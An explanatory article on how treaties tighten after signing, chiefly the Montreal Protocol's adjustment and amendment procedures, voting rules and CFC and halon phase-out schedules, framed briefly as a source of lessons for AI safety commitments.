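# Built-in tightening in environmental treaties: the Montreal Protocol, the Paris Agreement and what AI safety commitments could borrow

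## How a treaty can become stricter after it is signed

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, and making it stricter normally means negotiating again. Some treaties avoid this with a built-in tightening mechanism, or ratchet, which is a rule included from the start and meant to make the treaty's requirements stricter later, not weaker. The two best-known examples are in environmental treaties. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and its parties (the states that have accepted it) can lower those limits by a decision that binds them all. The Paris Agreement of 2015 requires each country to submit a new climate pledge every five years, and each pledge is expected to go further than the last.

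People who draft AI safety commitments have a similar problem. They have to write rules now for systems whose abilities may be quite different within a year, and they want the rules to keep up.

### Ozone and greenhouse gases

The ozone layer is a part of the upper atmosphere where ozone gas shields the ground from harmful ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic chemicals that manufacturers once used in products from fridges to hairspray. According to NOAA (2026), the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency, air currents carry CFCs and similar chemicals up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet radiation breaks them apart. This releases chlorine and bromine, which interact with cloud particles over Antarctica and destroy ozone. The International Science Council's *Happy birthday to the Montreal Protocol* (2022) recounts that scientists discovered in the mid-1970s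 that the layer was thinning, and that a British Antarctic Survey team found the "hole" a decade later. The council cites modelling which projects that the protocol will prevent around 2 million cases of skin cancer a year by 2030. Recovery is slow because the chemicals stay in the air long after people stop using them.

Industry first replaced CFCs with HCFCs, which deplete ozone less, and then with HFCs, which do not deplete it. But HFCs warm the climate, some of them thousands of times more strongly than carbon dioxide.

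Greenhouse gas emissions as a whole are much harder to cap than ozone-depleting chemicals. A few companies and sectors made and used most of those chemicals, and the International Science Council notes that firms able to supply a substitute had a clear business opportunity. Carbon dioxide comes from burning coal, oil and gas in power stations, vehicles, factories and homes. The main difficulty is how much of an economy has to change to stop using these fuels. Counting them is less of a problem, since officials could do that at mines and ports much as they count CFCs at factories and borders. Zaelke (2026), in *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World Twice*, calls cutting carbon dioxide a marathon and cutting the shorter-lived climate pollutants a sprint. HFCs belong to the second group, which is why an ozone treaty could take them on.

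### A framework first, limits second

Governments dealt with ozone in two stages. The 1985 *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* commits its parties to take "appropriate measures" and to control activities "should it be found" that these damage the ozone layer, but it sets no limit on any chemical. Most of the rest concerns research, data exchange and a regular conference. Lawyers call this kind of treaty a framework convention. Its most consequential article was probably the short one that lets the conference adopt protocols, which are further treaties that set specific duties to carry out the framework's general aims.

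The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* uses the Montreal Protocol as its example of such a protocol, and says the two-stage method makes treaty-making simpler and faster. The dates are consistent with the claim about speed. Governments signed the protocol on 16 September 1987, two and a half years after they adopted the convention. The convention took effect on 22 September 1988, according to the United Nations' record of the 1985 Vienna Convention. The protocol followed only about three months later, on 1 January 1989, according to the International Trade Centre's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*. But scientists discovered the ozone hole in the same few years, so the framework can't explain all of the speed.

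Unlike the convention, the protocol set dated limits measured against a baseline, which for CFCs is the amount each party produced and consumed in 1986. The science was still unfinished during the negotiations. The atmospheric scientist Susan Solomon recalls, in the International Science Council's account, that aircraft were still taking measurements over Antarctica while governments were signing. The political scientists Charles Sabel and David Victor, whose book the council discusses, describe the agreement at that point as "thin" because negotiators only partly agreed on how dangerous ozone loss was. With so much unsettled, it made sense to include a process for revising the limits.

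### Signature, ratification and entry into force

Signing a treaty usually does not bind a state to it. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a state that has signed but not yet ratified must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, and even that duty ends if the state makes clear that it won't join. (This convention is separate from the Vienna convention on ozone.) A state formally consents to be bound when it ratifies the treaty, an act some states call acceptance or approval. The gap between signing and ratifying is meant to give a government time to win approval at home and pass whatever laws the treaty requires, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection. A treaty binds no one until it enters into force, which typically happens when a set number of states have ratified it, sometimes after a further waiting period.

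By default, states change a treaty by amending its text, which means negotiating and ratifying again. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an amendment does not bind a party that declines to join it, and the old version continues to apply between that party and those that have accepted the amendment. A treaty with several amendments can therefore have several versions in force at once, each with different members.

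The Montreal Protocol shows how long this can last. Its parties adopted four amendments in the 1990s, each under the name of the city where they met. Three years after the last of these, the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIV/1* (2002) recorded how many parties had ratified each one, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/1* (2012) repeated the count a decade later. (The secretariat is the UN office that services the ozone treaties.)

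| Amendment | Parties that had ratified, November 2002 | Parties that had ratified, November 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| London (1990) | 164 | 197 (all) |
| Copenhagen (1992) | 142 | 197 (all) |
| Montreal (1997) | 84 | 193 |
| Beijing (1999) | 41 | 183 |

The Beijing Amendment, which introduced limits on HCFC production among other things, needed only twenty ratifications to enter into force but did not do so until February 2002. By the end of that year, just 41 parties had accepted those limits. Mauritania was the last party to ratify, on 4 December 2014, fifteen years after the Beijing meeting, according to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP, 2014).

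Governments have not become much quicker to ratify amendments since. In October 2016 the parties met in Kigali and agreed to add HFCs to the protocol. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Status of ratification, acceptance or approval of the Kigali Amendment* (2025), Mali joined in March 2017, China in June 2021, India that September, the United States in October 2022, and Saudi Arabia and Pakistan only in autumn 2025. The Secretariat had aimed for universal ratification by the parties' meeting in November 2026. That month the count stood at 176 of 198, according to allAfrica's news report *Rwanda* (2026), which names the 22 missing states. They include Afghanistan, Sudan, Yemen and small island states such as Dominica, which suggests overstretched governments more than organised opposition. But the list also includes oil exporters such as Iran, Iraq, Qatar and Algeria, whose reasons may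 be different.

A treaty's new rules take effect later for a state that is slow to join. Madagascar ratified the Kigali Amendment on 10 August 2026 and became bound by it ninety days later, on 8 November, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Madagascar joins global effort against climate change* (2026). The freeze on HFCs for its group of developing countries had begun in 2024.

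This is only the default, and the law of treaties lets states write a different rule into a treaty. The *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* does so for its technical annexes. A new annex takes effect after six months for every party that has not objected in writing. The Montreal Protocol goes further. Its parties can make an adjustment, a decision that changes the limits on chemicals already covered and binds all parties, including any that voted against it, without fresh ratification. A state that ratifies the protocol therefore consents in advance to future limits on those chemicals. Adding a new chemical still takes an amendment, so HFCs had to go through this slower process.

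### Three forms of built-in tightening

Treaty drafters can decide in advance when the requirements will change, what they will change to, and who has the power to change them. The forms of tightening differ in which of these the drafters decide in advance.

Under a **fixed schedule**, the parties agree at the outset on both the dates and the content of each later step. In the Montreal Protocol, they agree that consumption of a chemical (production plus imports minus exports) will fall to one level by one year and a lower level by another. Madagascar's ratification committed it to cutting HFC consumption by 80 per cent from its early-2020s level by 2045, and that cut falls due without another vote. Whether governments ratify, comply or later reopen the schedule is still a political decision. The International Science Council points out that the protocol's targets also help industry, because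 companies can plan their research to match them. The weakness of a fixed schedule is that its numbers reflect what negotiators knew and could agree on when they met, so one that runs for three decades will almost certainly be wrong somewhere.

With a **review joined to a power to bind**, the treaty sets when and how its limits can change, but not what the new limits will be. Experts report at set intervals, and the parties may then adopt stricter limits that apply to everyone. Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol are the model case. The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) requires the parties to base them on expert assessments, and the latest of these, the World Meteorological Organization's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), draws on the work of hundreds of scientists. Both the review and the power to bind are necessary. The Vienna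 Convention already obliged its conference to review the science, but the conference could not set a limit in response without a new protocol and a new round of ratification. Even with both in place, the parties still have to decide whether to act, how far to go and how soon. They can also use the same power to loosen a limit, so the treaty becomes stricter only while enough parties want it to.

**Scheduled national pledges** require each state to submit a pledge by a fixed date but let it choose the content. Under the Paris Agreement, each country writes its own "nationally determined contribution". Each contribution is expected to improve on the last, but the agreement doesn't specify by how much. States commit to little when they join, which makes it easier to get nearly all of them to do so. This form also leaves the most to later politics, because every government must decide again in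 each round how much to cut.

The three forms differ most when governments do nothing. Under a fixed schedule, the limits still tighten, and a party that wants to stop them must persuade the others to change the text. Under a review with the power to bind, inaction leaves the existing limits in place. Under scheduled pledges, a government that has lost interest can submit a weak or late pledge without persuading anyone. A treaty can combine forms, as the Montreal Protocol does with a fixed schedule and a power to bring its dates forward.

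### Three tests of success

"The treaty got stricter" can mean at least three things, and they can come years apart.

A stricter text is the easiest kind of tightening to check. The Montreal Protocol's text became stricter on 15 October 2016, when the Kigali meeting adopted limits on HFCs. A pledge under the Paris Agreement becomes stricter when a government submits a tougher target than its last one. Any later step requires the stricter text, but the text alone only states what governments intend to do.

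A harder test is whether the stricter limits are in force for the states that make or use enough of the substance to affect the result. Adjustments come close to passing automatically. Amendments don't, and the number of ratifications is a poor measure of whether they pass. The European Union and Japan had joined the Kigali Amendment by the end of 2018, but for nearly five years after its adoption it bound neither China nor India. By the end of 2022, all four and the United States had joined. None of them is among the 22 states still outside the amendment in November 2026, so it does better on this test than its lack of universal ratification suggests.

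A treaty should ultimately be judged by whether factories make less of the chemical and less of it gets into the air. By November 2026 the parties had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The evidence on HFCs is more recent. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties have met their first targets and that world production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. One year of decline is encouraging but limited evidence, and a fall in use after a treaty doesn't prove that the treaty caused it, since firms may have been switching anyway.

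The state of the environment in any single year is a poor measure of how countries are behaving. The Antarctic ozone hole of 2026 was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, even though most countries gave up CFCs long ago. NOAA attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica, and estimates that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak.

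Governments' own figures are not always enough. Measurements of HFC-23, one of the most potent greenhouse gases that the Montreal Protocol controls, do not match the emissions countries report. At their November 2026 meeting, the parties discussed the gap, encouraged one another to share atmospheric data voluntarily, and asked their scientific panel for more analysis.

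## The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure, step by step

Article 2(9) of the Montreal Protocol sets out the procedure for adjustments, which the parties adopted at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. The steps are, in fixed order, an expert assessment, a proposal, a decision, a formal notice and a waiting period.

### From expert report to binding limit

Every adjustment must be based on an expert assessment. Article 6 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* requires the parties to assess their control measures at least every four years, beginning in 1990. They must convene panels of experts at least a year before each assessment, and the panels then have one year to report. There are three assessment panels, one on science, one on environmental effects, and one on technology and economics. The technology panel has five specialist committees, according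 to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), a reporting service that covers UN environmental talks. The panels' current reports are due by the end of 2026, and the parties will consider them in 2027.

Maintaining this expertise costs money, and in November 2026 the parties slightly reduced the reporting they require. The Ozone Secretariat reports that the committees on foams and on methyl bromide, a pesticide, will now have to report only every two years unless the parties need more.

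After an assessment, the parties may make an adjustment but don't have to. Someone has to propose a change, and the Secretariat must circulate the proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. At the meeting, the parties must make "every effort" to reach consensus, which in practice means finding a text that no party formally opposes. They can vote only if those efforts fail.

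After the parties adopt an adjustment, the UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty's records as its depositary, notifies them all. The adjustment enters into force six months after the notice unless the parties chose another date. For example, the parties adopted the changes in *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1995) in Vienna on 7 December 1995. The notice went out on 5 February 1996, and most of the changes took effect on 5 August, though the parties chose 1 January 1997 for methyl bromide. Including the six months for the proposal, this timetable takes about fourteen months. Waiting for a new assessment first could add a year or more.

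### Who can block an adjustment

The voting rule has changed once. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) prints the original wording in brackets beside its replacement. Under the 1987 rule, an adjustment needed the votes of two-thirds of the parties present and voting, and those parties had to account for at least half of all consumption of the controlled substances. Countries that together used more than half of the chemicals, which at the time meant the industrialised countries, could therefore block a change however few they were.

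The original 1987 text made it somewhat harder to cancel a scheduled cut than to adopt a new one. As reprinted in *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018), it provided that the planned halving of CFCs would go ahead unless two-thirds of the parties, together accounting for at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. Countries with just over a third of consumption could therefore have protected the cut.

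In London in 1990, the parties changed the rule on adjustments. The Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment (1990)* replaces the consumption test with separate majorities among the Article 5 parties and among all other parties. Article 5 parties are developing countries that had used little of the chemicals and get later deadlines and financial help. The parties kept the overall two-thirds requirement.

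If 150 Article 5 parties and 50 other parties vote, an adjustment needs 134 votes in total, including at least 76 from the Article 5 parties and 26 from the others. Twenty-five of the other parties could block it on their own, while the Article 5 parties would need 67 votes against it. Under the old rule, developing countries with little consumption could also have blocked a change if enough of them voted against it, but the new rule guarantees that no adjustment passes if most of them vote against it.

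The consumption test would probably have worked less well over time anyway. Industrialised countries had to give up the chemicals first, which would have reduced their share of world consumption and therefore their weight in a vote. The countries with the latest deadlines would have ended up with most of the blocking power.

The new rule was an amendment, so it needed ratification and entered into force only on 10 August 1992. The old rule still applied when the parties adopted their first adjustments at the same London meeting.

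It probably made no difference, because the parties did not vote. The news outlet Sentient Media reports that the Montreal Protocol's members didn't vote on anything until 2016. Six of the seven rounds of adjustments came before then, and the parties adopted none in 2016. They probably adopted the seventh, in 2018, by consensus too.

The voting rule may still matter. Melissa Blue Sky, a lawyer at the Center for International Environmental Law, told the outlet that consensus works only because a vote could follow. Her claim is plausible for one or two holdouts, who would do better to bargain for a concession than to be outvoted, but less so for a group large enough to defeat the proposal in a vote. Most of the industrialised countries could do that, as could a third of all parties plus one.

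### What an adjustment can and cannot change

Most adjustments change how much of a chemical each party may produce or consume, and by when. Article 2(9) doesn't limit the size of the change. In 1990 and 1992 the parties used adjustments to turn the original halving of CFCs into a complete phase-out. They can also use adjustments to change the terms for developing countries covered by Article 5. In 1997 they gave these countries a separate baseline for production of the original CFCs and halons (chemicals used in fire extinguishers), based on the average for 1995 to 1997 or 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower.

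The parties can also adjust each chemical's ozone-depleting potential, which compares the damage it does with that of the same weight of CFC-11. The protocol uses these values to add different chemicals together, so a tonne of CFC-115 counts as 0.6 tonnes and a tonne of halon-1301 as 10. Many limits apply to a group of chemicals together, so changing one chemical's value changes how much each tonne of it counts towards the group's limit. In 1995 the parties lowered the value for methyl bromide from 0.7 to 0.6. This probably did not affect its percentage cuts, because methyl bromide is alone in its group and the same value applies to its baseline.

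Since the Kigali Amendment on HFCs, the parties have been able to adjust global warming potentials in the same way. These values compare a chemical's warming effect with that of carbon dioxide. Many HCFCs have no value listed in the protocol's annex and count as zero until the parties add one.

Under Article 2(10), the parties can add a substance to the protocol, or remove one, only through the amendment procedure in the Vienna Convention on ozone, not by adjustment. The original text was less clear. It referred to the convention's procedure, but a further sentence, which appears in brackets in the 1993 handbook, provided that such decisions would "become effective" once two-thirds of the parties voting had accepted them. One could read this as letting a vote add a chemical without ratification. The London Amendment deleted the sentence.

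Adjustments and amendments often work in sequence. The London Amendment added another group of CFCs and required parties to phase them out by 2000. Two years later in Copenhagen, the parties used an adjustment to move that date to 1996.

An adjustment can only tighten limits that a state has already accepted. If the parties brought forward the HFC cuts, the change would presumably not apply to the 22 states that have not joined the Kigali Amendment, which introduced those cuts.

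### No way to opt out

A party that already accepts limits on a chemical can't exempt itself from an adjustment to them. It can't object in writing, as it could to a new technical annex under the Vienna Convention. Article 18 also forbids reservations, which are statements a state makes when joining a treaty to exclude some of its terms. A state can't avoid past adjustments by joining late, because Article 17 requires new parties to take on the obligations that apply when they join, subject to the special terms for developing countries.

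A party can escape an adjustment completely only by leaving the protocol. It can give notice of withdrawal after four years under its first CFC limits, and the withdrawal takes effect a year later. An adjustment normally takes effect six months after parties are notified of it. A government that gave notice of withdrawal on the day it was notified would therefore still spend about six months under the adjusted rules, although the next cut might not fall due in that time. After it left, the remaining parties would have to ban trade with it in the controlled chemicals, as they must with any state outside the protocol.

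Article 5 parties have one partial safeguard. If such a party cannot meet a limit because financial help or technology has not arrived, it can notify the Secretariat. The parties must consider the case at their next meeting, and in the meantime they may not start non-compliance proceedings against it. The limit still applies unless the parties decide otherwise.

### Adjustments and amendments compared

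In 1997 the parties adopted adjustments and an amendment at the same meeting, which allows the clearest comparison of the two procedures. *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1997) contains the Secretary-General's letter of 5 December announcing both. The adjustments entered into force the following June. The amendment could not bind any party until twenty had ratified it, and by November 2002 only 84 had done so.

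The table compares all seven rounds in the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* with the five amendments. Times are measured from the end of each meeting. Entries marked "about" are estimates that add the six-month default to the roughly two months that the notices took in 1995 and 1997.

| Meeting | Time until adjustments took effect | Time until every party had accepted the amendment |
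|---|---|---|
| London, June 1990 | About 8 months | Between 12 and 22 years |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 10 months | Between 10 and 20 years |
| Vienna, December 1995 | 8 months (methyl bromide: 13) | No amendment |
| Montreal, September 1997 | Under 9 months | More than 15 years |
| Beijing, December 1999 | About 8 months | 15 years |
| Montreal, September 2007 | About 8 months | No amendment |
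| Kigali, October 2016 | No adjustment | Incomplete after 10 years (176 of 198) |
| Quito, November 2018 | About 8 months | No amendment |

The right-hand column overstates the delay for an amendment's early supporters, who are bound long before the last party joins. The London Amendment entered into force after 25 months. The Kigali Amendment took 26, entering into force on 1 January 2019, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Both still took about twice as long to enter into force as the slowest adjustment in the table, and each left most governments unbound at first. Almost a year after the London Amendment entered into force, 65 parties had ratified it.

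Amendments also take up the parties' attention because, unlike adjustments, they need ratification. An Ozone Secretariat index lists about thirty decisions on bringing the amendments into force and getting states to ratify them, almost one for every yearly meeting from 1991 to 2025.

The requirement to ratify is the more likely reason that the two sets of changes from 1997 fared so differently. Their subject matter can't explain the difference, because the parties had already agreed to both. Subject matter may still account for some of the gap in speed. Adjustments deal with chemicals that governments have already agreed to control, often with substitutes on the market, so they may be easier to accept than controls on a new class of chemicals.

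An adjustment can take effect quickly but set deadlines years away. The 1997 round took effect in 1998, but it gave industrialised countries until 2005 to end most use of methyl bromide, and developing countries until 2015. The parties have also made adjustments less often over time, with five rounds in the 1990s and two since. The Secretariat's account of their November 2026 meeting mentions 22 decisions but describes no adjustment. One likely reason for the decline is that the older chemicals are nearly gone, so there is less to adjust.

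### Limits that legislatures never approved

Adjustments are fast because national legislatures do not vote on them, and this is also the main objection to them. The US Senate approved the protocol in 1988, when the treaty required countries to halve their use of CFCs. The Copenhagen adjustments, which took effect in September 1993, gave the United States an international obligation to stop using CFCs almost entirely by 1996. The Senate had not voted on either of the two rounds of adjustments that tightened the limit.

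A government can reply that its legislature approved the procedure, including the possibility of much deeper cuts. In the United States, this reply has a firm basis in statute. Congress incorporated the protocol into domestic law through the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, as the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, explained in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). The London meeting had made the first adjustments a few months before Congress acted. The act defines the protocol to include adjustments once the parties have adopted them, but amendments only once they have entered into force.

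Congress can also withhold this advance approval for a particular chemical. After the parties tightened the methyl bromide schedule in 1997, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to follow that schedule, but to be no stricter than the protocol as it stood on 21 October 1998. If the parties had later brought the dates forward, the treaty would still have bound the United States, but the EPA would probably have needed a new statute to apply the change at home.

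The lawsuit concerned a different kind of decision. The 1997 adjustment let parties keep using methyl bromide for "critical uses", to the extent they jointly agreed. In March 2004 they granted the United States 8,942 tonnes for the following year. Up to 7,659 tonnes could be new production, and the rest had to come from existing stocks. The parties also called on each government to allow new production only where its stocks fell short. The EPA authorised the full 7,659 tonnes. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that US stocks were large enough for the country to need less new production, and that the EPA had broken the law by ignoring the parties' conditions.

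The court ruled against the group, holding that the parties' decisions on critical uses are not "law" under the Clean Air Act and that federal courts cannot enforce them. The protocol contains no detailed conditions for these exemptions, so the judges regarded the clause as an agreement to agree later. As a comparison, they wrote that if treaty partners met and agreed to lower highway speed limits to 45 miles per hour to save fuel, nobody would think the meeting had changed US law.

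The judges also worried that treating the decisions as law would raise constitutional problems, because Congress would then have either handed lawmaking power to an international body or allowed others to amend a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's consent. A week later, Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a post on an international law blog, noted the immediate interest in this part of the opinion. The case note *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2017) classes the remarks as dicta, comments that the court did not need to decide the case, so they carry less weight than the ruling itself.

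Both sides in the lawsuit agreed that the decisions were not adjustments, so the court did not rule on whether adjustments are enforceable. Its constitutional concern could also apply to adjustments, since they too change US obligations without a new Senate vote. The Clean Air Act's definition shows that Congress meant to accept adjustments, but it does not settle whether the Constitution allows Congress to accept them in advance.

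The objection still seems weaker for adjustments than for the critical-use decisions. A legislature that reads Article 2(9) can see which chemicals an adjustment may affect, what it may change and how the parties must adopt it, but the protocol does not set out the conditions for a critical-use exemption. Legislatures also keep some control afterwards. In a separate opinion, Judge Harry Edwards cited an earlier ruling that Congress may denounce a treaty. Overriding an adjustment at home would not release the country from its duty to the other parties, who could respond through the protocol's non-compliance procedure. They did not use that procedure over the EPA's methyl bromide rule, and they later approved more critical uses for 2006.

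## CFCs and halons: from a half cut to a full phase-out, 1987 to 1996

The parties first used adjustments on the chemicals they had started with, five CFCs and three halons. In 1987 they agreed to halve their consumption of those CFCs but only freeze their consumption of halons. In 1992, after a second round of adjustments, they required industrialised countries to give up halons by 1994 and CFCs by 1996, apart from a few uses the parties judged essential.

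### The compromise of 1987

From July 1989, the original *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* limited each industrialised party's CFC consumption to its 1986 level. The limit was to fall to 80 per cent of that level in July 1993 and 50 per cent in July 1998. Halon consumption was only to be frozen at its 1986 level, from 1992. Production had similar limits, but a party could exceed them by 10 per cent of its 1986 output (15 per cent from 1998) to supply developing countries or to take over production from another party.

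Even the halon freeze was in doubt until late in the talks. A UNEP draft for the 1987 conference offered a choice between freezing halons after the first scientific review in 1990 and only deciding at that point whether to freeze them. The final text was closer to the stronger option, since it set the date and left only the mechanisms for later.

Richard Benedick, who led the US delegation, recounts in *Ozone Diplomacy* that the United States, supported by Canada and the Nordic countries, wanted eventual cuts of up to 95 per cent. The European Community, a large exporter of CFCs, wanted little more than a cap on production. The Soviet Union obtained a clause that let a country add to its 1986 baseline the output of factories it had already planned and contracted for, if it finished them by the end of 1990 and kept its consumption below half a kilogram per person.

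The science supported some action, but it was not yet clear how much was needed. In 1985 the British Antarctic Survey had reported that the springtime ozone layer above its Halley station was about a third thinner than in earlier decades. Some scientists blamed chlorine from CFCs, while others suspected unusual winds or the solar cycle. Research flights in August and September 1987 found high levels of chlorine monoxide, a product of the reaction between chlorine and ozone, in the same air that had lost its ozone. This was strong evidence that CFCs were to blame, but scientists were still analysing it when governments signed the Protocol. The negotiators had relied mainly on models of future global ozone loss, which gave them a reason to cut CFCs but no obvious reason to eliminate them.

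### London, 1990: zero by 2000

By the time the parties met in London in June 1990, they had much better evidence. According to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990), the head of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) told them that an assessment in 1988 and 1989 had confirmed CFCs as the cause of the Antarctic losses and found a measurable decline in ozone over the middle latitudes of both hemispheres during the previous two decades. Stations in central Europe and Canada showed losses of nearly 0.5 per cent a year. The middle-latitude finding probably mattered more politically, because most people in the countries that made and used CFCs lived at those latitudes.

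Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, told the meeting that a freeze followed by a halving would not save the ozone layer. Even if all production stopped at once, Tolba said, the Antarctic hole would take 80 years to close.

Governments had already accepted the main conclusion at their first meeting, in Helsinki in May 1989, when they declared that they would phase out CFCs no later than 2000. The declaration had no legal force, so the London meeting had to turn it into binding limits.

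Most of the argument was about speed and money. Many industrialised countries wanted to end CFC use by 1997, and many said their national programmes were already well ahead of the treaty. Thirteen of them signed a separate London declaration, which the Ozone Secretariat reprints in its 1993 handbook. The signatories included Australia, Canada and West Germany, but not the United States, the Soviet Union, Japan, Britain or France, though Britain's prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, called for higher targets and shorter deadlines when she opened the meeting.

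Developing countries were more wary. One delegate complained that CFC quotas had forced their country to turn away investors, and that developing countries had to keep their use 70 per cent below that of developed ones. Several said they could meet the deadlines only with more money and technology from richer countries.

One group of observers argued that delegates should pay less attention to the final date than to the total amount of CFCs produced before it. It calculated that Tolba's proposals would allow about 5.5 million tonnes worldwide and the European Community's about 2 million. If these figures were right, the Community had gone in under three years from resisting deep cuts to proposing some of the deepest.

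The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed in 1990 in London* (1990) limits CFCs to 50 per cent of the 1986 level from 1995, 15 per cent from 1997 and zero from 2000. It limits halons to 50 per cent from 1995 and zero from 2000, except for essential uses with no adequate substitute.

The countries that wanted 1997 did not get that date, but in the CFC article the parties committed to a review in 1992 with the stated aim of bringing the cuts forward. This commitment is more specific than the protocol's general duty to review its controls, because it sets both the year of the review and the direction of the intended change. The parties did not have to agree on anything in 1992, but a government that wanted to keep the existing dates would have to argue against an aim it had already accepted.

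### Copenhagen, 1992: zero by 1996

The evidence of ozone loss grew more serious before the review. In autumn 1991 the protocol's scientific panel reported that ozone over the middle latitudes was thinning in spring and summer as well as in winter. Sunlight is stronger in the warmer months and people spend more time outdoors, so the same loss of ozone exposes them to more ultraviolet radiation. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 12 December 1991* (1991) cited recent science as showing that protecting the ozone layer required tighter controls on CFCs and halons than those of 1987.

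In early February 1992, NASA announced that its aircraft had measured record levels of chlorine monoxide over New England and eastern Canada, and warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic. About a week later, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would stop producing CFCs by the end of 1995, with limited exceptions.

The Arctic hole, the most alarming forecast drawn from the chlorine measurements, did not appear that spring. The measurements were sound, but the stratosphere warmed before the chlorine could destroy as much ozone as scientists had feared. By the time this was clear, the United States had already committed to the new date.

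*The Fourth Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*, an article by a London School of Economics scholar, says that more than 100 states sent representatives to the Copenhagen meeting in November 1992, and describes the meeting as a response to the continuing deterioration of the ozone layer. India Environment Portal's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines* likewise says that reports of faster depletion spurred the decision to bring the deadlines forward.

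The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed in 1992 in Copenhagen* (1992) cuts the CFC limit to 25 per cent of the 1986 level from 1994 and to zero from 1996. It cuts the halon limit to zero from 1994, with no intermediate step. The parties can still permit production or consumption for uses they agree are essential, an exception that the London schedule for CFCs lacked. Asthma inhalers became the best-known essential use.

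The new CFC deadline, 1 January 1996, was the one Bush had announced nine months earlier, so the date can't be credited entirely to the Copenhagen adjustment, at least in the United States. But the adjustment made the date binding on industrialised parties that had made no such promise, and Russia was later unable to meet it.

### What each version allowed

Suppose an industrialised country consumed 100 units of CFCs in 1986, with each chemical weighted by how much ozone it destroys. The table gives the most it could consume in each calendar year under each version of the treaty. The 1987 limits ran from July to June, so the figures for 1993 and 1998 assume the country spread its consumption evenly over the year.

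| Year | 1987 text | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1991 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1992 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1993 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| 1994 | 80 | 100 | 25 |
| 1995 | 80 | 50 | 25 |
| 1996 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| 1997 | 80 | 15 | 0 |
| 1998 | 65 | 15 | 0 |
| 1999 | 50 | 15 | 0 |
| 2000 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **875** | **645** | **450** |

The London schedule allowed 26 per cent less than the original over these eleven years, and the Copenhagen schedule 49 per cent less. The difference grows after 2000. The 1987 text had no further cuts after 1998, so it would have allowed another 1,000 units by 2020, while the other two versions would have allowed none beyond essential uses.

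For a couple of years, though, the London schedule was looser than the one it replaced. It dropped the cut to 80 per cent, which gave the country an extra 30 units in 1993 and 1994. A government could therefore have voted for "zero by 2000" and still faced looser limits until 1995. By the end of 1995 the two schedules would have allowed the same total, 550 units, and London's total would have been lower only after that. The dropped step may have mattered little in practice, since many industrialised countries were already ahead of their limits.

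The Copenhagen meeting closed this gap before it had much effect. The London meeting had removed the cut to 80 per cent, so the first cut in consumption of the original CFCs to take effect came in January 1994, when the limit fell from 100 to 25 per cent in a single step. The adjustment had entered into force only in September 1993. Governments and companies had known the new limit since November 1992, but that still gave them only thirteen months to prepare.

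The parties tightened the halon limits even more. Under the original text, a country that consumed 100 units of halons in 1986 could consume a total of 900 units from 1992, when the freeze began, through 2000. London cut that total to 550 units and Copenhagen cut it to 200.

These limits applied to consumption, and some factories in industrialised countries could stay open even after the limit reached zero. Under the Copenhagen text, a country that made 100 units of CFCs in 1986 could still make 15 a year after 1995 to meet the "basic domestic needs" of developing countries.

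### Later deadlines for developing countries

When the London meeting opened, the protocol had about 60 parties, which accounted for over 90 per cent of the production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals. Tolba was more worried about the hundred or so UN members that had not joined. They included, he said, two industrialising countries with more than a third of the world's people, clearly meaning China and India, which both attended as non-parties. If their citizens bought refrigerators that ran on CFCs, the growth in CFC use could cancel much of what other countries had cut.

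The 1987 text had tried to attract such countries by giving them more time to comply. A developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person could meet each limit ten years later than an industrialised one, as long as it stayed below that amount. Countries that qualify for this delay are called Article 5 parties. In London, a delegate from a developing country outside the protocol said that the country's consumption per person put it between the two sets of rules, and asked the parties to accommodate it.

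The baseline was also generous, because it was based on consumption in 1995 to 1997, up to the same 0.3 kilograms per person. A country's use could therefore grow for several years without making the later cuts harder, and the growth could even increase its allowance. The ceiling did little to restrain populous countries, since a country of a billion people would be entitled to 300,000 tonnes a year.

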